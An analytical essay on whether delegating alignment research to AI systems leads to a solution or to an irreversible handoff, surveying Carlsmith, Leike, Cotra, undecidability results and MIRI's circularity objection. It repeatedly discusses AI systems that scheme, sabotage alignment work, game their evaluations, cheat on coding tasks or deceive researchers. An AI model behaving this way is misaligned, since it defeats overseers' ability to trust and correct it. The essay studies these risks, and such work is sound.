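# Whether the alignment problem becomes unsolvable once AI systems take over alignment research

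## What it means for AI systems to take over alignment research

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody can check its work. Alignment research studies how to do this and how to tell whether a particular system is aligned. The field is small. Figures in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article from early 2026, imply that about six hundred researchers worked full-time on catastrophic AI risk in 2025. The companies that build the most capable systems expect to hand much of the work to the systems themselves. Some researchers think this is the most likely way to solve alignment, while others think that nobody could notice or repair a failure afterward.

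Alignment concerns what a system is trying to do. An aligned system may be too weak to succeed, and a system aligned with a fraudster will help with the fraud. The computer scientist Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, adds that alignment is testable only if someone specifies the intention before the outcome is known. Otherwise, people can call almost any harm "unintended" afterwards and count it as misalignment.

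### Three kinds of alignment work

Some kinds of alignment work are easier to automate than others. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Cotton-Barratt (2026) divides the work into empirical research, conceptual research and direct work on particular systems. Suppose a company suspects that its new model flatters users. Empirical research would mean training copies of the model on different data and counting the flattering answers on a fixed test. Conceptual research would mean asking whether the test measures flattery or mere politeness, and how much a good score shows if the model can recognise a test. Direct work would mean fixing the model that ships next month, for instance by combing through its training data or supervising it while it trains. Cotton-Barratt compares empirical work to science and direct work to engineering.

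He counts designing benchmarks as conceptual work, although in practice the same people usually design a benchmark and run the experiments on it. He reasons that running experiments takes much the same skills as capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able, so the experiments will probably be automated whether or not anyone pushes for it. Choosing what to measure lacks a comparable signal of progress. The AI developer Anthropic draws the same contrast in *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), which says that benchmarks exist for common failures such as deception, but that measuring the success of alignment research remains "enormously challenging".

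In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws the border slightly differently, sorting research by how people evaluate it. He groups mathematics with the experimental sciences because mathematicians have strong, settled ways of checking a proof. Conceptual alignment research is then whatever neither experiment nor formal proof can settle, so people have to judge it mainly by argument. This border is more useful for the question of handing work over to AI systems, since much of that dispute is about which results anyone can check.

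If AI systems automate experiments long before they automate conceptual research, developers could have enormous research capacity but only doubtful measures of alignment to direct it at. Cotton-Barratt thinks that optimising hard for the best available alignment metric might then produce a worse system than training it according to one's best guess. He also thinks that whoever automates conceptual research well has roughly finished the job, because the resulting systems could prepare the automation of everything else. In his view, good empirical and direct work mostly gains time, because with each new generation of AI it is again unclear whether the old techniques still work.

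### From assistant to handoff

At the assistant stage, a person picks the question and interprets the answer, and the AI system does pieces of the work in between. Transformer cites a four-level scale of automation by the researchers Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton, and places the practice of early 2026 at the lowest level, where procedures written by people automate parts of many tasks. At later stages, AI systems take on longer pieces of work. The researcher David Africa projects that, in a moderate case, people could delegate open-ended empirical machine-learning work by mid-2027, but not a full research cycle.

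The next stage is the "alignment MVP", named after the software industry's "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that does the job. Carlsmith defines it as AI labour that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. This excludes a system that could do the work but sabotages it, and one that runs experiments very well but cannot judge which are worth running.

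Handoff, sometimes called deference, is the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful part in the safety or quality of the research. An alignment MVP can exist without handoff, because its definition allows its safety to depend on human supervision. Carlsmith thinks this could be true even of AI researchers well above human level. Supervision would not have to slow the work down, since humans could examine results while the research continues and step in only when they find a problem.

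Handoff does not imply an alignment MVP either. A company in a race could stop checking its systems' research before the systems deserve that trust, and so reach handoff without an alignment MVP. It might not even notice. If staff still sign every report but can no longer assess what they sign, their signatures affect neither safety nor quality, and they no longer play a "meaningful part". Carlsmith expects the choice of how much to involve people to depend on trade-offs, including how much competitiveness a developer loses by keeping them involved. Handoff is also narrower than "handover", which means giving AI systems the future as a whole and which Zvi argues against in *AI #197*, a December 2026 issue of his newsletter. A society could in principle delegate alignment research and still make its other decisions itself.

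### Where the idea came from

In March 2022 Jan Leike, who was working on alignment at OpenAI at the time, proposed an alignment MVP (minimum viable product) on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He reasoned that humans might not be able to find a once-and-for-all solution, but that they could aim lower and build a system just aligned enough to speed up alignment research, then use it to align more capable systems. He saw from the start the drawback that such a system would probably be close in design to one that speeds up AI progress in general. He was optimistic mainly because he thought judging alignment research was easier than producing it, a point he repeated in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation.

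OpenAI turned the proposal into a programme. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the announcement of 5 July, set the goal of "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which the company would then run on vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence step by step. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team and gave themselves four years. Their plan for the first automated researcher had three parts:

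1. Train it on tasks that people find hard to evaluate, with AI systems helping in the evaluation (scalable oversight), and study how the training carries over to tasks nobody can supervise.
2. Validate it by automated searches for bad behaviour and for suspicious structures inside the model.
3. Test the whole pipeline by training misaligned models on purpose and seeing whether the methods catch them.

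OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the four years. Within a year, in May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an article in *Fortune*, cites half a dozen anonymous sources who agreed that the team never got anything near the promised share. Managers routinely turned down its requests for extra capacity, and one source said that nobody had ever specified how to calculate the 20%. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The team had little chance to try the idea, so the episode is poor evidence about whether it would work, but it does bear on how far one can rely on a company to fund such a plan. Leike now leads alignment science at Anthropic and, as Transformer reports,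 still wants a model that matches human alignment researchers and that they trust more than themselves. He conceded in January 2026 that the field is working on "easy mode" because its models are not yet superhuman.

At the end of 2026, AI systems can do a good deal of the empirical work under human direction, but their conceptual judgement is in doubt. They write code, run experiments, plot the results and audit other models. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported that AI agents had found training methods that reduced ten kinds of alignment failure, though as measured on benchmarks that people had made. In November, Zvi's *AI #195* covered TASTE, an Anthropic benchmark of taste in AI safety research. With a shortcut removed, scores have been falling over time, and those of some OpenAI models have dropped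 below chance, though Zvi adds that the "right" answers may partly be matters of opinion. The same month, his *AI #193* quoted Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, which warned that the company may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. That warning is about AI development as a whole, and none of these reports describes an alignment MVP.

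### Three senses of "unsolvable"

People who call the alignment problem unsolvable can mean quite different things.

- No solution exists. No method, whoever devises it, would make very capable AI systems aligned. Carlsmith leaves room for a close relative of this case, in which no amount of research at the level of top human experts is enough, even with the help of the better systems it leads to. The choice would then be to refrain from building superintelligence or to find ways of enhancing human researchers.
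- Humans cannot recognise a solution. A correct method may be sitting among the research papers, and nobody can tell it from a convincing wrong one. OpenAI made recognition part of its goal in 2023: solving the problem was to include evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community.
- A failure can no longer be corrected. People may see perfectly well that a system is misaligned and have no means left of stopping or retraining it.

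One of these claims can be true without another. A solution can exist without anyone recognising it. A failure can be impossible to repair even when everyone can see it, and one that stays hidden for years can be easy to repair once somebody finds it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues focus on recognition in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that automated research could lead to compelling but badly misleading safety assessments even if no system is scheming, that is, covertly and strategically pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

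Handing alignment research to AI systems cannot change whether a solution exists, but it can affect whether people recognise one and whether they can still correct a failure. Leike starts from a further claim, that humans may be unable to find a solution by themselves, and automation is supposed to remove that difficulty.

### What the undecidability theorems rule out

Several papers argue from theoretical computer science that alignment is undecidable or unverifiable. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives the basic argument. Suppose the intended behaviour is written as a judge J(i, o), a program that approves or rejects an output o for an input i. A system is aligned if J approves its output for every input. Suppose also that a verifier V could read any system's code and always report correctly whether the system is aligned.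 An adversary could then write a system M that runs a copy of V on M's own code and does the opposite of the verdict. If the verdict is "aligned", M gives an output that J rejects; if it is "misaligned", M gives only outputs that J approves. V is wrong about M either way, so no such V can exist. Rice's theorem (1953) generalises this result. If some programs have a property that concerns what they compute and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

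The result depends on requiring V to handle *any* system. Melo and colleagues stress this themselves and show how to build systems that come with a guarantee. One way is to start from components with proven properties and combine them only by operations that preserve those properties. Another is to run J on every output and substitute a harmless default whenever J rejects it. The second method requires a model that always finishes its computation, which isn't assured for a language model running as an agent in an open-ended loop unless its designers limit the number of steps. It also requires writing down J, which is most of the difficulty.

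Testing a system on every possible input is impractical. A system that takes L-bit inputs has 2^L possible inputs. At 300 bits, which is less than forty characters of ordinary text, that is about 2 × 10^90 inputs.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) counts a program as safe if it never performs some forbidden action. Anyone who watches a program for long enough will catch any violation, but he shows that no checkable set of rules can clear every safe program without also clearing some unsafe ones. His example is a program that searches the even numbers above two for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not settled. Whether a program is safe up to a time limit is decidable, but in the worst case the check takes about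 as long as running the program up to that limit. From simulations on 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle concluded that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. He says he does not estimate how likely deployed systems are to do harm.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can decide in general, from a certificate that a system is safe now, whether it will stay safe after it next modifies itself. Adding a second AI system as supervisor does not help, because a supervisor able to audit a fully general system is as general as that system and as hard to certify. In his account, a fixed, finite system can still be verified at a given moment, though doing so is often impractical. The limit applies to any procedure meant to certify every possible successor,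 including one followed by a committee of human experts, so it is not an argument specifically against handing alignment research to AI systems. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that for any checker there are truths it cannot verify, so AI systems are limited "in ways similar to humans".

The theorems therefore support the claim that no solution exists, but only a strict version of it, in which a solution must include a general certificate. Although they are about verification, they are separate from the worry that people won't recognize a solution. That worry is that AI researchers could produce work that people cannot judge, but that better-informed people or people with better tools might, so the gap can grow or shrink. The theorems apply equally to every checker, before and after the handoff, and have no bearing on whether anyone can still switch a system off.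 They do count against the hope that a sufficiently brilliant automated researcher will someday deliver a test valid for all future systems.

Großmann takes the computability results further than most, under the heading that alignment is not solvable. He grants that they are worst-case results and that narrow, well-specified objectives may be achievable, but he denies that alignment can be reliably guaranteed across open-ended use. His other argument does not depend on computability. Human values conflict, shift over time and may shift under the influence of AI systems, so there is no fixed target. This argument is stronger against alignment with "human values" than against alignment with what a developer intends on a given occasion, and like the computability results, it applies whoever does the research.

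### The two readings

On the first reading, automating alignment research leads to a solution. At some point AI systems do this research at least as well as the best human experts, and people have good enough reason to rely on them. Each generation then aligns its successor at least as reliably as human researchers would, and much faster. Mistakes happen, but the process finds them before they do lasting damage.

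On the rival reading, handoff is irreversible. Once people play no meaningful part in the research, either nobody outside the process can detect a flaw in time or nobody has the power to undo it. More research does not help, because the flawed systems are doing it. The outcome then depends on how well aligned the systems were at handoff.

A toy calculation makes the two views comparable. Let q be the chance that a generation of systems introduces a serious flaw, and r the chance that someone finds and repairs the flaw before the next generation builds on it. If these chances are the same for every generation and independent between generations, the probability of getting through n generations without an unrepaired flaw is (1 − q(1 − r))^n. With q at 2% and thirty generations, that probability is about 94% when r is 90%, and about 55% when r is zero. The numbers are invented, and the independence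 is doubtful, since successors may inherit a blind spot from the systems that built them. Those who expect a solution think that q will fall as the researchers improve and that r will stay high. Those who see a point of no return think that r will fall sharply at handoff and that nobody will know q. An irreversible handoff could still turn out well if q is small enough by then, so irreversibility alone does not make it a mistake. Showing that it is one also requires estimating how human researchers would fare on their own over the same period.

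## The case that automation is the way to a solution

People who favour handing alignment research to AI systems usually do so because they expect human researchers working alone to run out of time. Carlsmith's 2025 essay gives the fullest version of the argument. Leike has defended a similar one since 2022, and Ajeya Cotra, a senior adviser at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), explained hers in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. None of them treats success as assured. Carlsmith thinks the plan has "a real shot" at success but could plausibly fail at several points.

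### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, more capable AI systems speed up the research that produces still more capable ones. In the safety loop, people who can use capable AI systems safely get better at handling the next ones. He most fears that the capabilities loop will accelerate while the safety loop barely starts, because alignment work still depends on a small number of people working at human speed.

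Suppose, using invented numbers, that alignment would take human researchers ten years, and that they would have ten years at the present rate of AI progress. If AI labour speeds up capabilities research tenfold but not alignment research, they have one year and finish a tenth of the work. The argument for automating alignment research fails if alignment needs little work, or if companies or governments hold capabilities research back for long enough. Carlsmith also wants such restraint, but he doubts that the world will manage much of it.

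In Cotra's default scenario, a company automates AI research and development almost entirely and then has perhaps twelve months before it reaches a superintelligence that nobody can control. She wants to use those months to move AI labour from capabilities research to protective work, above all alignment. Each generation of systems would help to control and align the next. She compares this with the spread of cars, which made drive-by shootings possible but were also available to the police. She thinks people imagine the problems a new technology will cause in more detail than the responses it will make possible.

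But unlike a police car, an AI system may have aims of its own, and Cotra doesn't assume that the early systems will be trustworthy. Developers would have to combine several ways to control and inspect them until they felt able to rely on the results. Checking everything would slow the research down, but developers who checked too little would give the systems the power to take over.

Her plan also needs some luck with timing. There has to be a period when AI systems are very useful for safety research but not yet uncontrollable, and people have to notice it coming. She thinks this period would have to last at least six months to a year without any special effort to slow down. If a system went from general competence to superintelligence within days, nobody could respond. The order in which AI systems gain skills also matters, because systems that excelled only at improving AI would bring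 the danger closer without helping against it. She worries less about this for alignment than for, say, policy design, because much safety research resembles ordinary machine-learning research and her friends who do it already get large speedups from AI. Developers could also set automated AI researchers to work on whatever skills are missing.

### The alignment MVP argument

The loops are one reason to want automated alignment research. Carlsmith also gives a reason to think it is a sensible first target however fast AI progresses. He compares two paths to an aligned superintelligence. Humans could do all the alignment research themselves, or they could first build an alignment MVP, an AI system that safely does this research at least as well as the best human experts.

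1. An alignment MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. An aligned superintelligence could do alignment research safely, so it would itself count as an MVP. Weaker systems could qualify too, and Carlsmith assumes that they are no harder to make safe.
2. If humans could build an aligned superintelligence by their own labour, they could therefore also build an MVP.
3. Having built it, they could still finish the job, since they would now have research at least as good as their own and much faster.
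4. So the MVP path is open in every world in which the humans-only path is open.
5. It may be open in other worlds as well, where humans could never align a superintelligence themselves but can get as far as an MVP, which helps them with the rest.

Leike similarly argues in his January 2026 post *Alignment is not solved* that if humans could work out how to align superintelligence, a trustworthy model that matched them at alignment research could too.

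Steps 1 to 4 are close to true by definition, and they only establish that the path exists. Building a helper first is often a waste of effort, as in Carlsmith's example of building an AI to fold your laundry. It makes sense when the task is hard to do alone and the helper would make a large difference and be much easier to build than the task is to do. The practical case therefore requires an MVP to be *much* easier to build than an aligned superintelligence, which is a stronger claim than step 1. Carlsmith believes this but grants that people dispute it, since almost all of the difficulty might lie in safely automating top-level research. He expects a superintelligence to be more likely than an MVP to scheme, better at tampering with the evidence from tests, and harder for people to supervise or confine. For step 5, an MVP that is only faster than the best humans would save time, but it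 would have to be at least somewhat better than them to solve a problem they couldn't solve at any speed.

Step 3 also assumes that people know when they have an MVP. The definition includes the word "safely", so the argument doesn't cover a company that mistakes a capable but misaligned system for an MVP. A post on Anthropic's alignment blog describes two outcomes. If the early capable models are well aligned, the remaining work gets much easier. If they are inclined to sabotage the work or hold back, then at best the researchers are severely hindered because they can't trust their best tools, and at worst they trust them anyway and fail to notice the damage or can't undo it.

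Dickens (2025), in *Alignment Bootstrapping Is Dangerous*, objects to the whole plan. He thinks a company that intends to have AI solve alignment has admitted that it can't solve the problem itself, and is proposing to use a novel technique on a problem of unknown difficulty. He says he can tell this is a bad plan without a specific argument for why the technique would fail. His objection is compatible with the MVP argument, which only compares two ways of building superintelligence. Both could be bad, and someone who thinks so can conclude that nobody should build superintelligence. Carlsmith allows for this, and thinks that even if neither path works, automated research would be useful as a source of evidence that the problem really is that hard.

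Some critics deride automating alignment research as getting AI to do our "alignment homework". Carlsmith points out that hardly anyone makes this complaint about automating coding or cancer research. He adds that an older picture, in which people build an aligned "seed AI" that keeps its aims while it improves itself, also had an AI doing alignment research. He thinks the camps are divided over how much of the alignment problem humans must solve before they can rely on AI help.

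### The comparison with other sciences

Even an AI system that could do excellent alignment research and isn't scheming might not do it. Developers train a system on judgements of its work, so if they can't tell good work from bad, they may train it to do the wrong thing. It may appeal to the biases of the people who assess it, or game the assessment in some other way. Developers may also not know how to interpret or evaluate what it produces.

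Carlsmith takes some comfort from the fact that other kinds of research share these problems. Coding models already cheat on the kinds of tasks that make up capabilities research. If a company asks an AI system for a plan to build more capable AI, the system may defer to the company's mistaken views and produce a plan that will fail. Such problems slow down the use of AI to build more capable AI, so developers have a strong incentive to solve them. Companies will also want AI systems that match top human experts in biology or physics, where good work is also often hard to recognise. By the time they have such systems, there should be methods for judging the work that also apply to much of alignment research.

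How much carries over depends on how people judge work in each field. Capabilities research often has the simplest test, which is whether a number, such as a language model's error in predicting text, improved. Carlsmith compares empirical alignment research to sciences such as biology, which rarely have such a simple test but have a good record because researchers keep correcting their mistakes through new experiments. He compares conceptual alignment research to philosophy and to forecasting the distant future, where people keep disagreeing.

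Empirical alignment research has some advantages over biology or neuroscience. Researchers can read and alter everything inside a model, repeat an experiment exactly, and run it at computer speed. Alignment experiments also often need less computing power than capabilities experiments. That would change if ordinary training from scratch turned out to produce schemers, because researchers might then have to repeat that compute-intensive stage many times with variations.

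Carlsmith himself qualifies this reassurance. Failures outside alignment research tend to do less damage. If a capabilities experiment goes wrong, the company tries again, but a flaw in the case for an AI system's safety may leave nobody able to try again. The help may also come too late. During a rapid takeoff, companies might automate AI research first and turn to biology only later, or they might train systems on tasks with clear scores until the systems became capable enough to handle tasks without them. Such systems would be more powerful, and so more likely to scheme. A schemer could also do good work in biology and sabotage only the alignment research, so success in one field would be little evidence about the other. His main reservation is that conceptual alignment research may be harder to judge than any of the sciences he compares it with.

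One reader of the essay raised a different objection to the comparison. Suppose someone gives an AI system $100,000 and promises it a reward if it turns the money into $1 billion. After a year, the owner has lawyers and accountants look for foul play and pays the reward if they find none, without ever having to judge a business decision. Carlsmith had partly anticipated this, noting that such slow signals are scarce and awkward to train on. The reader answered that people reached the moon without having practised on earlier moon landings. If the reader is right, much of the economy could run on AI labour without anyone learning to evaluate work that is hard to judge, because bad work would eventually be discovered. This objection seriously weakens the argument from economic incentives, but it doesn't affect the observation that empirical alignment research gets quick feedback from experiments,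 which Carlsmith needs for the next step.

### From experiments to conceptual research

Carlsmith assumes that reaching safe superintelligence will require a lot of conceptual research, but he is cautiously optimistic that reaching an MVP won't require major conceptual advances beyond what people can make themselves. He argues that this isn't circular, because building an AI that can do physics doesn't require much progress in physics. Developers mainly need a lot more empirical research of the kind they already do. They could therefore automate empirical research first, use huge amounts of it to improve methods for evaluating AI work, and then rely on those methods to automate conceptual research.

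The methods fall into two groups, which Carlsmith calls output-focused and process-focused evaluation. To judge a textbook on string theory, for example, you can check its claims (output-focused) or ask who wrote it and how carefully others reviewed it (process-focused). People usually mix the two. When a colleague shows them an argument, they also know that the colleague is probably trying to get it right, but they may not know this about an AI system. Leike argued in his 2022 post *alignment mvp* that if people couldn't evaluate alignment proposals even with AI help, they would be equally unable to adopt good proposals from human researchers. That holds for judging a proposal by its content, but human authors also give their readers some evidence about the process.

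For output-focused evaluation, automated researchers could test many versions of scalable oversight, that is, of AI help in judging work. Carlsmith suggests experiments such as these:

- Keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Then see whether physicists from other fields, who can't assess string theory directly, can use the model to arrive at the same results.
- Plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and measure whether AI help lets them catch the errors.
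- Ask a model to forecast events that happened after its training data end, and compare its forecasts with what happened.
- Build a simulated civilisation, have AI systems predict its future or the effects of a policy, and run the simulation to find out.

In each case the experimenters know the right answer or can find it, but the people using the method don't know it. Researchers hope that a method that works in these cases will also work where nobody knows the answer. Philosophy has fewer settled answers to test methods against than physics does, but Carlsmith thinks philosophers agree fairly well on what counts as a strong objection or a novel argument, even when they disagree about the conclusions.

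Process-focused evaluation relies on a similar inference. Suppose people can assess answers to physics problems of difficulty level 1 and 2 but not 3. They train a model on level 1 and check whether it also does well on level 2. If it does, they have some evidence that it will do well on level 3. Automated researchers could run such tests at enormous scale, record how models behave in many kinds of situations, and look for principles that predict that behavior. They could also study models' internal workings to learn whether a model is trying to do good work, which would help even if nobody could assess the work itself.

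Carlsmith excludes schemers here, since a schemer could deliberately behave well on levels 1 and 2. Another reader pointed out that the inference can fail without any scheming. A model might learn to produce research that looks good to humans rather than is good, and the difference might only matter at level 3. Experiments with independently known answers offer partial protection, because they expose a model whose work is wrong but persuades the graders. However, conceptual alignment research mostly lacks such answers.

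Leike's version puts more weight on measurement. In January 2026 he listed several areas of alignment research in which progress already had a score. One such score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR. Let w be the accuracy of a weak supervisor, s the accuracy of a strong model trained on correct answers, and p the accuracy of the same strong model trained only on the weak supervisor's answers. Then

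PGR = (p − w) / (s − w).

With w at 60%, s at 90% and p at 84%, PGR is 0.8, so the method has closed four fifths of the gap. An automated researcher can try thousands of methods and score each one by its PGR. But computing PGR requires knowing the correct answers, so researchers can measure it only on tasks that people could have supervised, even though it is meant to show how well a method would do without supervision.

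His other main example is automated auditing. One AI agent tries to get the model under test to misbehave, for instance by threatening it with an imminent shutdown that it can avoid only by harming people, and a separate model judges what happens. Leike called this a very imperfect measure of how aligned a model is, but the best available. By that measure, Anthropic's models improved markedly between May and November 2025, and he wrote that simple changes to the training data had almost eliminated one type of misbehaviour. A year earlier, he had thought that heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by reward) might make models deceptive in ways developers couldn't manage.

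He acknowledged that Anthropic had spent a good part of 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria of success and made little headway, and he wasn't sure why. Alignment research as a whole is such a task. He nevertheless thought that developers could work around models' weak research judgement. They could train models on examples of good taste, or let them try many dull ideas, filter the findings, and repeat the most interesting experiments before believing the results. Even if people had to keep making the decisions that require taste, automating the rest of their work would still multiply what they could do, because those decisions took up only a small fraction of their time. In an informal poll in late 2025, managers of alignment teams said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants.

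The poll is decent evidence that the tools were already useful. The point about working time is weaker, because a quick decision can determine whether the following months of work are worth anything. If people keep making those decisions once AI systems do everything else, the safety loop can run only as fast as people decide. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether many cheap experiments can make up for mediocre choices of what to test. They often can in engineering, but running a test more often doesn't help when the open question is whether it measures the right thing.

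### Two objections to the plan as a whole

Another objection posted under Carlsmith's essay was that capabilities research might be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. Capabilities research can eventually be judged by objective measures, such as revenue or the world's output of chips and electricity, even if the work is hard to judge along the way. Alignment research ultimately relies on human judgement, which can be wrong. A failed capabilities project can also be restarted, whereas an alignment failure may be permanent. If this difference is inherent, no amount of effort on automating alignment research will remove it. And because there is no agreed way to estimate the risk, the people least worried about it will move fastest.

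Carlsmith largely agreed. He thought it very possible that capabilities research is easier to automate, shared the worry about the least cautious developers, and repeated that restraint would be important even if automated alignment research worked. This weakens his case for automation, which began from the difficulty of restraining capabilities research for long. If the safety loop is slower by nature, automation reduces the amount of restraint needed, but the plan still depends partly on restraint that is hard to sustain. Automating alignment research would still be worthwhile, since a slow safety loop is better than none, but this gives no reason to expect it to keep up with capabilities research.

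The reader also suspected an unintentional shell game, in which the hard work moves unnoticed between the stages before and after the MVP. If humans remain a necessary part of the process, he argued, the research isn't really automated, and a company can't quickly turn large amounts of computing power into large amounts of alignment research. The argument from the two loops depends on being able to do this. Carlsmith also suggests that the AI systems might only need to do short, limited tasks, which would make them safer. But an MVP is supposed to perform *all* the cognitive tasks of alignment research, including making sure that the pieces add up to a workable plan. The reader suspected that people would need major conceptual advances for a system that could do this.

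In reply, Carlsmith suggested that anyone with this worry treat the MVP as a system that is ready for handoff and can make and pursue coherent long-term plans, which he thought would change little in his analysis. He repeated that people can review research without delaying it, and added that a judge of long-term plans doesn't need long-term aims, since someone could evaluate such a plan in five minutes in return for a piece of candy.

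The invitation settles the question of definition, but it makes the first step harder. A system that is ready for handoff must be safe without human checks, and one that pursues long-term plans has more of what scheming requires. This makes it somewhat less convincing that an MVP is *much* easier to build than an aligned superintelligence, and it leaves more of the alignment problem to be solved at the stage when humans have the least help. The weaker claim, that an MVP is no harder to build, still holds, and so do steps 1 to 4. Anyone who defends the plan needs to say which tasks people will still perform when the first MVP is built, and whether they can perform them fast enough.

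### What the companies have promised

The largest developers have adopted this approach in outline. According to Cotra, the published safety plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all involve relying increasingly on AI systems to make future systems safe as AI improves. Scalable oversight is central to Anthropic's plan and, under the name "amplified oversight", to Google DeepMind's. Some of the plans are more explicit than others about expecting a short critical period in which AI speeds up its own development. Cotra finds that none really specifies what share of the company's AI or human labour would go to safety once that period begins.

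This omission leads to Cotra's main doubt. If the plan fails, she thinks the most likely reason is that the companies never carried it out. Their competitors will be close behind, so they will see each month spent on safety as a month lost. A company with AI labour equal to 100,000 very able people might put the equivalent of only 100 on safety. That could still be more than its earlier human safety staff, but the rest would be making AI more capable. She thinks it is possible but less likely that early systems will be misaligned and will refuse to help or sabotage the work. Carlsmith similarly writes that shortages of time, staff, computing power and effort worry him more directly than the idea that alignment research can't be automated in principle or that early systems will sabotage it.

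The record so far gives this doubt some support. The companies already have most of their human researchers working on capabilities, and it isn't obvious why they would divide AI researchers differently. OpenAI did promise a specific figure in 2023, but according to Kahn's sources it never came close to keeping that promise. A defender can answer that human-level AI will be visibly dangerous in a way that earlier systems were not, and that this will change the companies' priorities. Even an unchanged share might be enough, because the alignment workforce would become more capable along with the systems it has to align, and because a shortage of computing power might slow capabilities research more than alignment research. Whether it would be enough depends on how much harder alignment gets with each generation of systems, which nobody knows.

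If lack of effort is the main obstacle, increasing it could help a lot. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%, and that the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. Cotra warns that a law requiring companies to devote half of all computing power to safety would be hard to enforce, because officials would have to decide project by project what counts as safety research. An agreement between the companies to do the same might break competition law. She also expects any large company to struggle to change direction suddenly, so she wants the share of AI labour devoted to safety to rise steadily beforehand. If companies honestly reported that share, along with the shares of their staff and of their model-adaptation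 work devoted to safety, outsiders could see whether it was rising before the critical period began.

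## The case that it is a point of no return

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They don't believe that having AI systems solve alignment first would prevent this. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, makes the narrower argument that automating AI research, including alignment research, brings dangers that human research doesn't and could end in a failure nobody can undo. He cites interviews with 25 leading AI researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, though a researcher could hold that view without believing the step is irreversible.

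### The charge of circularity

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish a weak and a strong version of the companies' plans. *iabied paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a critical review of their book, quotes their reply to the weak version, in which AI only helps people understand whether a system is aligned. They agree that a fairly unintelligent AI could help people read a model's internal workings. But they think this isn't a plan for aligning the model, just as knowing what goes on inside atoms isn't a plan for building a reactor that doesn't melt down.

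In the strong version of the plan, AI does all the alignment work. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a merely human-level AI couldn't solve the problem and, if it were honest, would tell you so. An AI that could solve it would have to surpass humanity's geniuses, and would be "too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy" (quoted in Josh Clymer's essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*). Researchers couldn't trust such an AI to solve alignment until they had already solved it.

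The book's online supplement adds that solving alignment probably requires a much better understanding of intelligence, a subject on which scientists have made little progress in seventy years. An AI able to make that progress would also be able to deceive researchers, who would be very unlikely to know whether its solution was correct, mistaken or a trap.

A calculation with invented numbers shows when the charge holds. Suppose people think there is a 70% chance that an AI system is aligned and will design a safe successor, and a 30% chance that it is scheming and will design an unsafe one. If they ask the system whether its design is safe, it will say yes in both cases, so the probability stays at 70%. Now suppose they have their own test, which passes every safe design and catches an unsafe one 80% of the time. If the design passes, the probability rises to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2), or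 about 92%. The system's answer is no evidence of safety here, but its work can still be useful if people can check it without relying on the system.

Carlsmith responded to the worry about circularity by arguing that building an AI that can do physics doesn't require much new physics. The comparison is imperfect because whether you can trust an AI alignment researcher is itself an alignment question, unlike the question of whether you can trust an AI physicist, which isn't about physics. Still, establishing that trust may be easier than aligning a superintelligence. Circularity is therefore a decisive objection only if every AI capable of helping enough is already too capable for people to establish that it is safe.

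Yudkowsky and Soares believe that handing alignment research to AI systems is a point of no return. The reviewer thinks their reasoning may resemble that of an earlier MIRI paper, which argued that any AI able to do such work would be goal-directed and generally capable enough to cause a catastrophe if it were misaligned. He finds that argument coherent but has very different intuitions about which tasks are needed, and he admits that neither side can do much better than argue by comparison. Clymer denies that the work requires an AI smarter than humanity's geniuses.

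The reviewer also quotes the philosopher Will MacAskill, who thinks Yudkowsky and Soares often conflate two meanings of "misaligned". The word can describe an AI that sometimes fails to do what its developers intended, or one that tries hard to disempower humanity whenever it can. People could probably get useful alignment research from an AI that is misaligned only in the first sense, so the charge needs a separate argument that the first AIs capable of doing the research will be misaligned in the second.

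To get around the dilemma, the reviewer proposes building systems that are far better than people at weighing large amounts of evidence but have little drive to do anything except predict. People could ask them which alignment strategies would produce which results. Such a system could be superhuman at prediction without being as dangerous as the book supposes. But nobody knows how far developers can raise an AI's ability to predict without also raising its ability to steer events, and people would still need reasons to believe the predictions.

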